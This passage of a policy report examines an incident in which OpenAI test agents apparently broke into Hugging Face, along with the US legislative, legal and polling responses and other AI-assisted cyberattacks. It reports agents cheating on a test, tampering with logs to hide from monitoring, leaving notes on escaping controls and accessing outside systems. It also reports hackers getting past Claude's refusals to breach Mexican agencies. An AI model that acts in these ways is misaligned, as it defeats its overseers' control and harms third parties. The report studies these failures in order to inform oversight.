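Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited these limits in a letter to OpenAI, along with later reports that OpenAI agents had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The investigators praised OpenAI for inviting them back twice and sharing more data each time. Their report is strong evidence of how the agents behaved during one week in July, but it can't establish how careful OpenAI was in the months before.

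### What Americans already thought

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) provides a good baseline for judging whether the intrusion changed public opinion. It reports a survey of 1,320 American adults, conducted between 16 June and 19 July, that repeated some questions from February and March. The survey ended two days before OpenAI named its models, but its last few days overlapped with Hugging Face's first disclosure.

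| View | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 points (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% | 39% | −2.4 points (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 points (+6.9 to +16.6) |

So two-thirds of Americans, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, wanted more regulation before almost any of them could have heard that OpenAI's agents had attacked a company. In the same survey, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security, and 6% expected it to help. The intrusion confirmed a fear that most people already had, which may have made it more persuasive but reduced the number of people whose minds it could change.

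The change in opinion about data centres shows the risk of attributing too much to one event. Opposition rose by nearly 12 points in about four months, before the OpenAI story broke, while views on regulation and on AI's overall effect barely changed. Opinion about one aspect of AI can evidently change a lot without this incident, and without a similar change in general opinion. If Annenberg had started its second survey in late July, observers would probably have attributed part of the rise to the Hugging Face intrusion.

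### What the later polls can and cannot show

Polls published after the intrusion found that many Americans were uneasy about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

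AP-NORC's 64% and Annenberg's figures don't show a trend, because the two polls asked different questions. Annenberg asked whether the government had done enough and what AI's effect would be, while AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development. Someone can think that AI is developing too fast because it threatens their job, and someone else can want more regulation without caring about the pace. Neither a fall from 68% to 64% between the polls nor a rise from 39% to 64% would be evidence that opinion had changed.

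AAA's surveys on driverless cars were more useful because AAA kept asking the same question. A similar test here would compare answers to one question before 21 July and soon afterwards, and would ask people whether they had heard of the intrusion. Even then, those who had heard of it might already have differed from the rest, since people who follow AI news closely may worry more or less than others. Interviewing the same people twice would help, and Annenberg could do this with its panel, since 1,241 of its summer respondents had also answered in the spring.

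The story could have influenced opinion without producing a visible jump in the polls. If 40% of adults heard about the intrusion and one in ten of them then decided that the government was doing too little, the national share holding that view would rise by four points. The margin of error on the change between Annenberg's two surveys was almost five points, so polls of that size could easily miss such a rise.

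Timing is another difficulty, because by early September people in the AI industry were publicly asking for development to slow down. Platformer's column on the METR report described the industry as "begging for a slowdown", and Moody wrote on 9 September about increasingly worried researchers making the same request. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts AI progress, quoted a recent public statement on AI risk by Dan Selsam, a prominent researcher still at the company (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Other incidents were also in the news by then. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found far more cases than the public knew about, most with no known harm.

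The employees' warnings are a particularly good rival explanation for AP-NORC's result because both the warnings and the poll question were about the pace of development. People may also find a warning from someone who builds AI more convincing than a complicated story about a test. But the warnings were not fully separate from the intrusion. According to Moody's headline, "recent developments" had prompted researchers to call for a slowdown, and the Hugging Face attack was the best known of those developments. The attack may have led insiders to speak out, which may in turn have made some people more worried. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, the researchers would then be amplification stations for the event as well as a separate source of alarm, and a poll taken in October could not separate the two effects.

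The intrusion may well have made Americans more worried about AI, but these polls do not show whether it did, or by how much. They do show that a large majority wanted more regulation before the story broke, so politicians could have cited public concern in August even without the Hugging Face attack.

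## The Hugging Face intrusion: what governments and AI companies did

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let the government order the shutdown of such models. Over the next four months, members of Congress demanded explanations from OpenAI, state attorneys general subpoenaed it, and California sued it. Most of the proposed laws were better suited to dangers other than the kind of intrusion that had drawn attention to them. The best known of them was still in committee at the end of November 2026.

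### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. When they did, Lieu cited OpenAI's disclosure and the White House's recent restrictions on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is time-stamped 1:07 p.m. on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Lieu and Moran had a solution ready before the public knew of the problem, much as Kingdon's account of policymaking would predict.

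The bill would require a covered company to keep the ability to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the whole system down. Despite its name, the bill would not give officials a switch of their own. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment and revise them every year. The department would also have to consider less drastic measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version.

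Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. DHS would consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, and could then order a response in proportion to the danger. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to obey the order while it waited for an answer. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could then only turn to a federal appeals court.

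Only the largest developers would qualify. The computing used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Penalties would run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, penalties would equal the $500 million revenue threshold after 25 days.

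### The exception for tests

An event would count as a covered incident if an AI system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hid what it was doing from a monitoring mechanism, caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct nobody intended, or escaped control by pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It would count only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

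OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, and Fox News concluded that the intrusion would "probably not" have triggered the shutdown power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to the same exception for structured tests and to a second difficulty, that the bill covers systems a company offers to others. The research model behind most of the July activity had no customers or sales.

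A government lawyer could still argue that OpenAI's exercise, ExploitGym, did not count as red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and agents running code on Hugging Face's servers had left any environment OpenAI controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a court could easily decide that the phrase includes ExploitGym.

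Without the exception, the intrusion would fit the description quite well. According to Liu, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. That sounds very much like concealment from a monitoring mechanism. Whether the agents were pursuing an unintended goal is harder to say, because they were trying to do well on the test OpenAI had given them.

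Lieu and Moran had a good reason to exempt tests. Researchers provoke bad behaviour to study it, as Anthropic did with its blackmail scenario, and a law that treated every provoked failure as an emergency would discourage this research. But the exemption could cover only events that stay inside the test environment. That would protect the research and still leave a company answerable when its agents break into someone else's computers.

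A rival bill comes closer to this. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act, whose text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) lists "Loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident, and that item has no exception for tests. A separate item covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". OpenAI designed its exercise to elicit hacking rather than such deception. The bill grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, so work on it also began before the scandal.

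### Would a kill switch have helped?

If the Kill Switch Act had been in force in July and had covered tests, OpenAI would have had to report to DHS by 4 August, because it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. OpenAI had publicly disclosed the incident before that deadline.

If OpenAI had treated the suspicious activity it traced on 27 June as a covered incident, it would have had to report it by 12 July, the second day of the break-in. If it had done the same in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet, DHS would have had a report by mid-June, about a month before the attack. A reporting rule therefore helps only if staff recognise incidents. OpenAI's staff did not, though the prospect of a $2 million daily fine might have made them look more closely.

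The shutdown power has the same weakness. OpenAI's staff decided in June not to stop the test, and they did not detect suspicious activity again until 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. Klonick's worry that people would demand an off switch was justified in this incident, because the people running the test did not realise they needed to stop it.

The case for the bill rests on other incidents that might happen. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees companies can shut down a powerful model when it malfunctions or escapes control. An agent that thousands of businesses use could start doing damage in many places at once. Its maker would need to have already built a fast way to stop it, ideally one that did not also cut off a hospital relying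 on the same model.

The bill's supporters can also point to events in June, when export controls meant to keep technology from foreigners cut off Americans as well. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used these controls to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic, officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the start of July.

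The Kill Switch Act would give officials more precise tools than their export powers and let companies appeal. Officials could use those tools only after a covered incident, and a researcher's report that a safeguard can fail probably wouldn't count as one. However, the bill would leave the export powers in place, so officials who found its conditions inconvenient could keep using those powers instead.

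Under the bill's current text, the public would still learn little about how agents fail beyond what companies chose to disclose. Nonpublic information that companies submitted to DHS would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and DHS would have to report to Congress only when it issued an emergency order. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, by contrast, publishes the crash reports it collects about driverless cars. There are good reasons to keep details of security flaws secret, but DHS could publish the number and type of incidents without revealing those details.

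### Letters, subpoenas and lawsuits

Officials who already had legal powers could move faster than Congress. On 3 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its evidence (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Their demand covered any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" on how to escape OpenAI's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). The same day, the House's cybersecurity panel asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing (Reuters, 2026, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI's AI agent security breach*).

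A demand to preserve records sounds like a formality, but it was useful here because OpenAI holds most of the transcripts and logs.

House Democrats followed with two letters on 10 August. Twenty-nine members signed the one to OpenAI, and 22 signed the one to Anthropic, whose agents had broken into three companies' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counts 51 signatures in total, though some members may have signed both letters. The signers asked how OpenAI monitors its agents during tests, which was a better question than those implied by most of the bills because it concerned what OpenAI's own staff could see. According to Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, they also cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some of OpenAI's earlier tests.

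Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). A month later, 26 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI. They argued that agents' escapes from tests showed the industry could not police itself (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). New York's Letitia James led the group, which included one Republican.

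Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, brought the first of two known lawsuits on 29 September. The suit accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-access law and asks for a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It does not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. The law LASST cites already forbids unauthorised access, but disobeying a court order carries separate penalties, so an order would give OpenAI a further reason to secure its tests.

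California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. Of all the official responses, this one most closely matches the August reports.

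OpenAI can contest the word "foreseeable" because the agents used previously unknown flaws, so nobody could have predicted the exact route. But Bonta does not need to show that anyone predicted it if staff had reason to expect some kind of escape, and they had seen an agent reach the internet in May.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigations. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and withheld the full list of incidents it knows about. The demand for that list matters beyond the lawsuit because a court could obtain records that OpenAI never offered to METR or Redwood.

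### An old bill and a new one

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already introduced a U.S. Senate bill in 2025. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems, with some tests using attackers as skilled as real ones, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. In September 2026 the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do to computer systems.

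The intrusion made the bill more topical but did not change what it would do. The intrusion does not show that too few people were measuring how well models hack. OpenAI was already testing its models for hacking ability in July, and the intrusion happened because that testing went wrong. A government programme might build a more secure test environment, or it might repeat OpenAI's mistake on a government network.

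Still, the programme would "systematically collect data on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents" for each system. If it did this well, a legislator who heard a viral story about an alarming failure could compare it with the measured rate of such failures under stated conditions, which nobody could do in July.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House on 3 September. According to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to publish standards for organisations that use agents. These would include keeping an inventory of every agent and a log of its actions that nobody can alter. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts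 to meet them.

Gottheimer complained that nobody can see the agents running loose in computer networks or verify who built them. Hugging Face had this problem when it could not identify its attacker. But an inventory lists an organisation's own agents, so it would not identify an intruder, which has no reason to register. Painter testified that OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with their logs, so logs that agents cannot alter would be more useful. Such logs would have helped investigators after the attack, and might have helped earlier if somebody had been reading them.

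Several companies supported the bill, including Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell security products and could gain customers from new standards. Another Democrat, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, proposed that the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. His proposal might not cover a research model that OpenAI was not selling.

| Measure | Older than the scandal? | Did its backers cite the intrusion? | Likely effect on this failure | Last reported stage |
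|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, text dated 13 July | Yes | Little, because it exempts tests | In a House committee, late November |
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | Yes, from 2025 | Yes, among other incidents | Uncertain, since a test caused the failure | Sponsors seeking a vote, mid-September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced 3 September | Gottheimer spoke of agents in general | Better logs, where organisations adopt the standards | Introduced |
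| LASST's lawsuit | No, but it uses an existing law | Yes | A further reason to contain agents | Filed 29 September |
| California's lawsuit | No | Yes | Aimed at the unsafe test itself, after the fact | Filed 16 November |

In June, before the intrusion, Moran introduced a separate bill on reporting AI incidents that fits the case better. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists dangers that include capabilities that could help someone carry out large-scale cyberattacks, for example by finding flaws and chaining them together. OpenAI's exercise was meant to measure such capabilities. Under such a rule, officials might have known how capable the models were before the agents attacked anybody, although that knowledge would not have made the test itself secure.

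### "If you break it, you pay for it"

Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI on 10 September and held a hearing on "Rogue AI" on 30 September. He said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Hawley summarised his position as "if you break it, you pay for it", meaning that developers should pay when their systems cause damage.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that injured parties may already be able to sue under state laws on negligence (failing to take reasonable care) and defective products. Criminal laws are harder to apply to agents, because they traditionally require proof of what a human intended, and no one at OpenAI seems to have intended an attack on Hugging Face. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company must pay for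 harm even if it took reasonable care.

The intrusion probably meets none of those three conditions. It exposed data and code, and nobody was hurt. Hugging Face would have had to rely on the older laws, and Ohm said "a lot of confusing case law" was to come.

A more basic limitation of liability is that it makes a company pay only for the harm it did. The July intrusion did little direct harm but had high signal value, in Slovic's terms, because it suggested that later ones could do much more. A company facing a modest bill might decide that better containment was not worth the money, even if the next escape could be far worse. Daily fines for unsafe testing, or an independent check before a test begins, would affect the company's decision sooner. Liability would still be useful for damage in ordinary use, such as a deleted customer database, where a court can price the loss.

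Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, addressed the cause more directly by recommending independent evaluations throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring during training and testing as well as after release. Rules like these would have covered OpenAI's research model. Hobbhahn also warned that monitoring may become much harder. Asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could not clearly interpret, he answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in language they could not fully understand.

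Some defences are much simpler. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He also said that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their own networks. A law aimed only at AI developers would leave these utilities as exposed to human hackers as they are now.

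### What prompted the September rush

Most of the Senate's activity came weeks after the intrusion became public. Hawley's investigation began 51 days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation on X. Coxon said Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and global competitors than about safety. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (ABC News, 2026) reported that lawmakers seemed to be responding to Coxon as well as to the attack. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support the inquiry.

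Solender reports that several new bipartisan efforts began the week after current and former employees of the two companies spoke out. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would sponsor it in the House.

The employees' warnings may therefore have done more than the intrusion to produce the September proposals. OpenAI's technical report, which made the failure look worse, had also appeared on 26 August, so Hawley may have had his own reasons to wait. Most likely, the employees' warnings made the proposals seem urgent, and the intrusion served as an example. Attributing every autumn proposal to the intrusion would overstate its effect.

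### Why no bill had passed

The White House opposed most of the proposals. On 7 August, President Trump said lawmakers wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business". On 14 September, he wrote on Truth Social that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". That month, American officials also urged the G20, a group of large economies, to take a hands-off approach to regulation.

Yet the same administration had cut off access to two of Anthropic's models in June without waiting for Congress. Its officials were willing to act against particular models but did not want lawmakers to write general rules. Foreign governments had noticed how much control this gave Washington over technology they depended on. Reuters reported on 22 July that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Lieu and Moran introduced a bill with that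 name the next day.

The bills were also short of time. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act on AI before leaving for a six-week recess that lasted until after the November election. Most bills in the Senate need 60 of 100 votes, and Congress has a poor record of following up on its own technology plans. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but Congress did little to carry it out.

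Competition with China gave some senators another reason to hesitate. At Hawley's hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that slowing down alone would put the United States at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which is so strict about the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely.

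Ernst's argument is a serious objection to Sanders's pause, which would stop American companies from training new models. It is a much weaker objection to rules on containing tests. OpenAI could have kept developing the same research model while watching the test more closely, and an agent that breaks into other companies gives the United States no advantage over China. Tighter security takes time and money, but far less than a pause would.

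Supporters of regulation also disagreed about how far federal law should limit state AI rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace state ones if Congress sets a reasonable standard, but opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would keep stricter state laws and override weaker ones. She had not published the new text when Broadband Breakfast covered the dispute a week later.

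Lieu still hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it does not pass by then, it will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. His position has improved because House Democrats, who will control the chamber from January, elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. Reintroducing the bill would also let him and Moran narrow the exception for tests.

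### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

In its first announcement, OpenAI said it was adding stronger protections around future training and tests. By September, a spokesman was referring senators to the company's published report on the incident and how it was improving its security. The report disclosed a lot, but outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's own description whether the new protections work. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to the information they needed to judge the models' safety for themselves.

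Such a check would need to examine how companies monitor their models. METR has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions telling a model how to behave. Lemkin's code freeze was such an instruction. Separating test data from live data, as Replit later did, works whether or not the agent follows instructions. The equivalent for OpenAI would be a test environment that blocks internet access even if an agent finds a flaw in the environment's software, and people who are required to investigate when something looks wrong.

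More than 1,100 technology workers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a letter urging the United States to support an international effort to develop ways of managing the pace of advanced AI. The letter goes far beyond test security, and it makes it hard to describe the companies as simply for or against regulation.

### How one disclosure led to others

Anthropic disclosed Claude's three intrusions nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic already had the evidence in its records, and the timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted the company to search them, or at least to publish what it found.

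A search of this kind can make a problem seem to grow suddenly when the agents haven't changed. Suppose ten companies each had three escapes during tests over the past year, and ordinary monitoring caught only one of the 30. After that case makes headlines, all ten companies search their old records and find 60% of the escapes. The number of known escapes rises from one to 18 within weeks, although the total is still 30. A newspaper could truthfully report 17 new cases, and readers would reasonably but wrongly conclude that agents were getting out of control.

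A first search may also miss incidents. Anthropic's July search missed its fourth incident because it had not included the right transcripts, not because anyone had hidden them. OpenAI, Anthropic and others later found far more cases. Each new search or legal demand is likely to raise the total again, and Bonta's lawsuit could do so if a court orders OpenAI to hand over its full list.

A company with no reported escapes may have better containment, or it may never have searched for escapes. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, raised a related concern that policymakers do not know the scale of agent incidents because many may never become public. Lawsuits and subpoenas could make this worse if they persuade other companies that it is safer not to look.

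The extra cases are still informative. Before Anthropic's disclosure, someone could reasonably have blamed the July attack on OpenAI's culture alone. The disclosure showed that tests at two leading companies had let agents into other organisations' systems, which justified asking every developer of such agents about its own tests. The causes differed, though. OpenAI's agents found flaws and used them to break through a barrier, whereas somebody had left Anthropic's test connected to the internet by mistake. Fixing those flaws would not have prevented Anthropic's problem, but a simple check of the connection before each test might have.

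To show whether escapes are becoming more common, companies would need to publish when each one happened, when they discovered it, and how many test runs they searched. If most of the escapes found in September had happened in the spring, the rise in reports would mainly be due to the search. If companies searched the same number of runs from each month and found more escapes in the later months, that would be much better evidence that the agents, or the tests, were getting worse.

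## Serious AI incidents that drew little attention

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to look for agents that had escaped from their own tests. Over the previous year, criminals and spies had also used AI agents to break into governments and companies. Some of those attacks arguably did more harm than the Hugging Face intrusion, but none drew a comparable response from American officials, an example of what Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation.

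### The breach of nine Mexican agencies

Between December 2025 and February 2026, hackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into nine Mexican federal and state agencies. They took 195 million identities and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle records and nearly six million records on property and its owners, according to Gambit Security, a company that later recovered the attackers' files (Live Science, *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*). Claude carried out about 75% of the remote hacking. It refused some requests and prompted the hackers for proof of authorisation, but they got around its safeguards in 40 minutes.

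Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million figure probably includes companies, duplicates and people who have died. SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* reports that the country's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the findings. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) mentions official denials but still classes the breach as an actual harm, in text labelled as AI-generated. Gambit also stood to gain from publicity. It announced $61 million in funding a day after first publishing its findings, and cited them in the announcement (Gambit Security, 2026).

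A second company, Dragos, supports at least part of Gambit's account in *AI in the Breach*. Dragos analyzed more than 350 files from the attack on one victim, the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey. The hackers had shown no interest in the equipment that runs the water system. They asked Claude to survey the utility's office network, and Claude identified a gateway to the control systems as a valuable target and tried to log in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the hackers reached the control systems.

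Dragos wrote that public discussion had sometimes amplified "fear and hype" about AI attacks on infrastructure, and that current models gave attackers no new abilities against industrial equipment. But it saw a danger that an AI could point out such equipment to intruders who would otherwise have overlooked it.

### JadePuffer and the Chinese campaign

On 1 July 2026, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reported what the security company Sysdig considered the first ransomware attack that a language model carried out from start to finish. The agent, which Sysdig named JadePuffer, encrypted 1,342 configuration records on an unnamed victim's live database server and deleted the originals. It never saved the key, so the victim could not recover the records even by paying the ransom.

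Sysdig had good evidence that software was doing the work. After one failed login, the agent found and fixed the fault within 31 seconds, and its code was full of comments explaining why it had chosen each target. But Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions and does not know where it got the database login. A person may have supplied both the target and the login.

The Chinese campaign came earlier and was much better known. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reported that a group the company believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, while Claude did 80–90% of the work. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information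 as secret.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's disclosure because it contained no technical traces that other investigators could look for.

| Incident | People or records harmed | What the AI did | Who announced it, and how | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican agencies | 195 million identities and tax records, plus others | About 75% of the remote hacking | Gambit, in a blog post and a later technical report | Two Mexican agencies dismissed the findings |
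| Monterrey water utility | Intruders got into the office network but not the control systems | Picked out the control systems and tried to get in | Dragos, in a technical report | Senators heard about it from a Dragos witness |
| JadePuffer | 1,342 configuration records, beyond recovery | Apparently the whole attack | Sysdig, in a blog post | Little or no known response |
| Chinese campaign | Private data from a few of about 30 targets | 80–90% of the work | Anthropic, in a public announcement and full report | Congress held a hearing that also covered other technologies |
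| Hugging Face intrusion | Limited internal data and four private code collections | The whole attack, which nobody had requested | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, in public statements and full reports | Letters, subpoenas, a Senate hearing and a lawsuit by California's attorney general |

Far more people had reason to worry about their own data after the Mexican breach than after the Hugging Face intrusion. The incidents in the table have no exact ranking, though, because a stolen tax record and a destroyed configuration record are different kinds of loss.

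### The storyteller

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, argues that little about the OpenAI incident was new and that earlier incidents should have caused the same alarm. It attributes much of the difference in attention to how the incidents were presented. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own test failures and stressed their importance. Lesser-known security companies reported the Mexican breach, and Anthropic never issued a dedicated alert about it like the one for the Chinese campaign. Only a few specialist outlets covered JadePuffer. The essay also cites Claude Mythos Preview, which broke out of its test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction. Anthropic described this failure deep inside a 244-page system card in April 2026.

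The essay concludes, "As important as the story, it seems, is the story teller." The Chinese campaign only partly supports this claim. A famous company announced it prominently, and it made front pages. But by the essay's account, the strongest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, and the story had faded by the new year. A well-known company can apparently draw attention to an incident without getting officials to act.

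The next table lists several other possible explanations. It splits the Hugging Face intrusion in two because, for five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

| | Mexican breach | JadePuffer | Chinese campaign | Hugging Face, 16–20 July | Hugging Face, from 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading AI developer announced it | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
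| The public knew who the victim was | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The victim confirmed it | Two agencies dismissed it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The victim was American | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| It was an accident | No | No | No | Apparently not | Yes |

The two Hugging Face columns are the most useful comparison because the intrusion was the same in both. In the first five days, Axios and the security press covered the story, which already had a named American victim and an attacker that Hugging Face described as fully autonomous. After OpenAI admitted responsibility, general news outlets around the world covered it, and two members of Congress introduced a bill within two days. A named American victim and an autonomous attacker had therefore not been enough on their own to draw this wider attention, at least in that short time.

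On 21 July, a much more famous company was telling the story, and the supposed crime had turned out to be an accident. Because both changed at once, nobody can tell which mattered more. Attention to the first story may also have been growing already, since Axios did not cover it until 20 July.

### Somebody to blame

After an accident, officials have a company to question. Nobody has publicly identified the people behind the Mexican breach or JadePuffer, and Chinese spies are unlikely to cooperate with a congressional inquiry. OpenAI, by contrast, has an office in California, a court can demand its records, and senators can invite its chief executive to testify. State attorneys general could also act against it under existing laws.

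This may explain more of the official response than presentation does. But it doesn't fully explain the neglect of the Mexican breach, because Anthropic and OpenAI had supplied the models the hackers used. Legislators could have asked both companies how long the misuse went on before they noticed. When a criminal is involved, people may blame the criminal and think less about the company whose product made the crime easier.

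Corroboration probably mattered too. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that the victim and the company responsible each gave an account of the July intrusion. None of the other incidents had accounts from both sides. A journalist covering the Mexican breach had to decide whether to believe a new security company or the government agencies that dismissed its findings, and one covering JadePuffer had no victim to contact.

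The simplicity of a story only partly explains why some incidents drew more attention than others. "Hackers used a chatbot to rob the Mexican government" is as easy to understand as "an AI escaped and cheated on a test". JadePuffer is also memorable, because the agent demanded a ransom for data that it had made impossible to recover. The July intrusion, however, had a plot familiar from science fiction, in which the machine acts against its makers. Before anyone had named OpenAI, one reader commented under Hugging Face's first disclosure that it was "Literally the plot of terminator 2".

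Timing probably also helped OpenAI's incident draw attention. AI security was already under debate in Washington in July, after the government restricted Anthropic's models in June. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman was in Washington a week after the announcement to argue for a quick release of the company's latest model. But Sysdig published its account of JadePuffer only three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, in much the same political climate, and hardly anyone in politics reacted, so good timing was not enough without some of the other advantages.

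### Was the July intrusion new in kind?

The rival view is that people paid more attention to the July intrusion because it deserved more. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it showed "the highest level of autonomy that we’ve seen" from a language model in a hacking operation. His claim is hard to reconcile with Sysdig's assessment of JadePuffer, unless a person had a larger part in that attack than Sysdig thinks.

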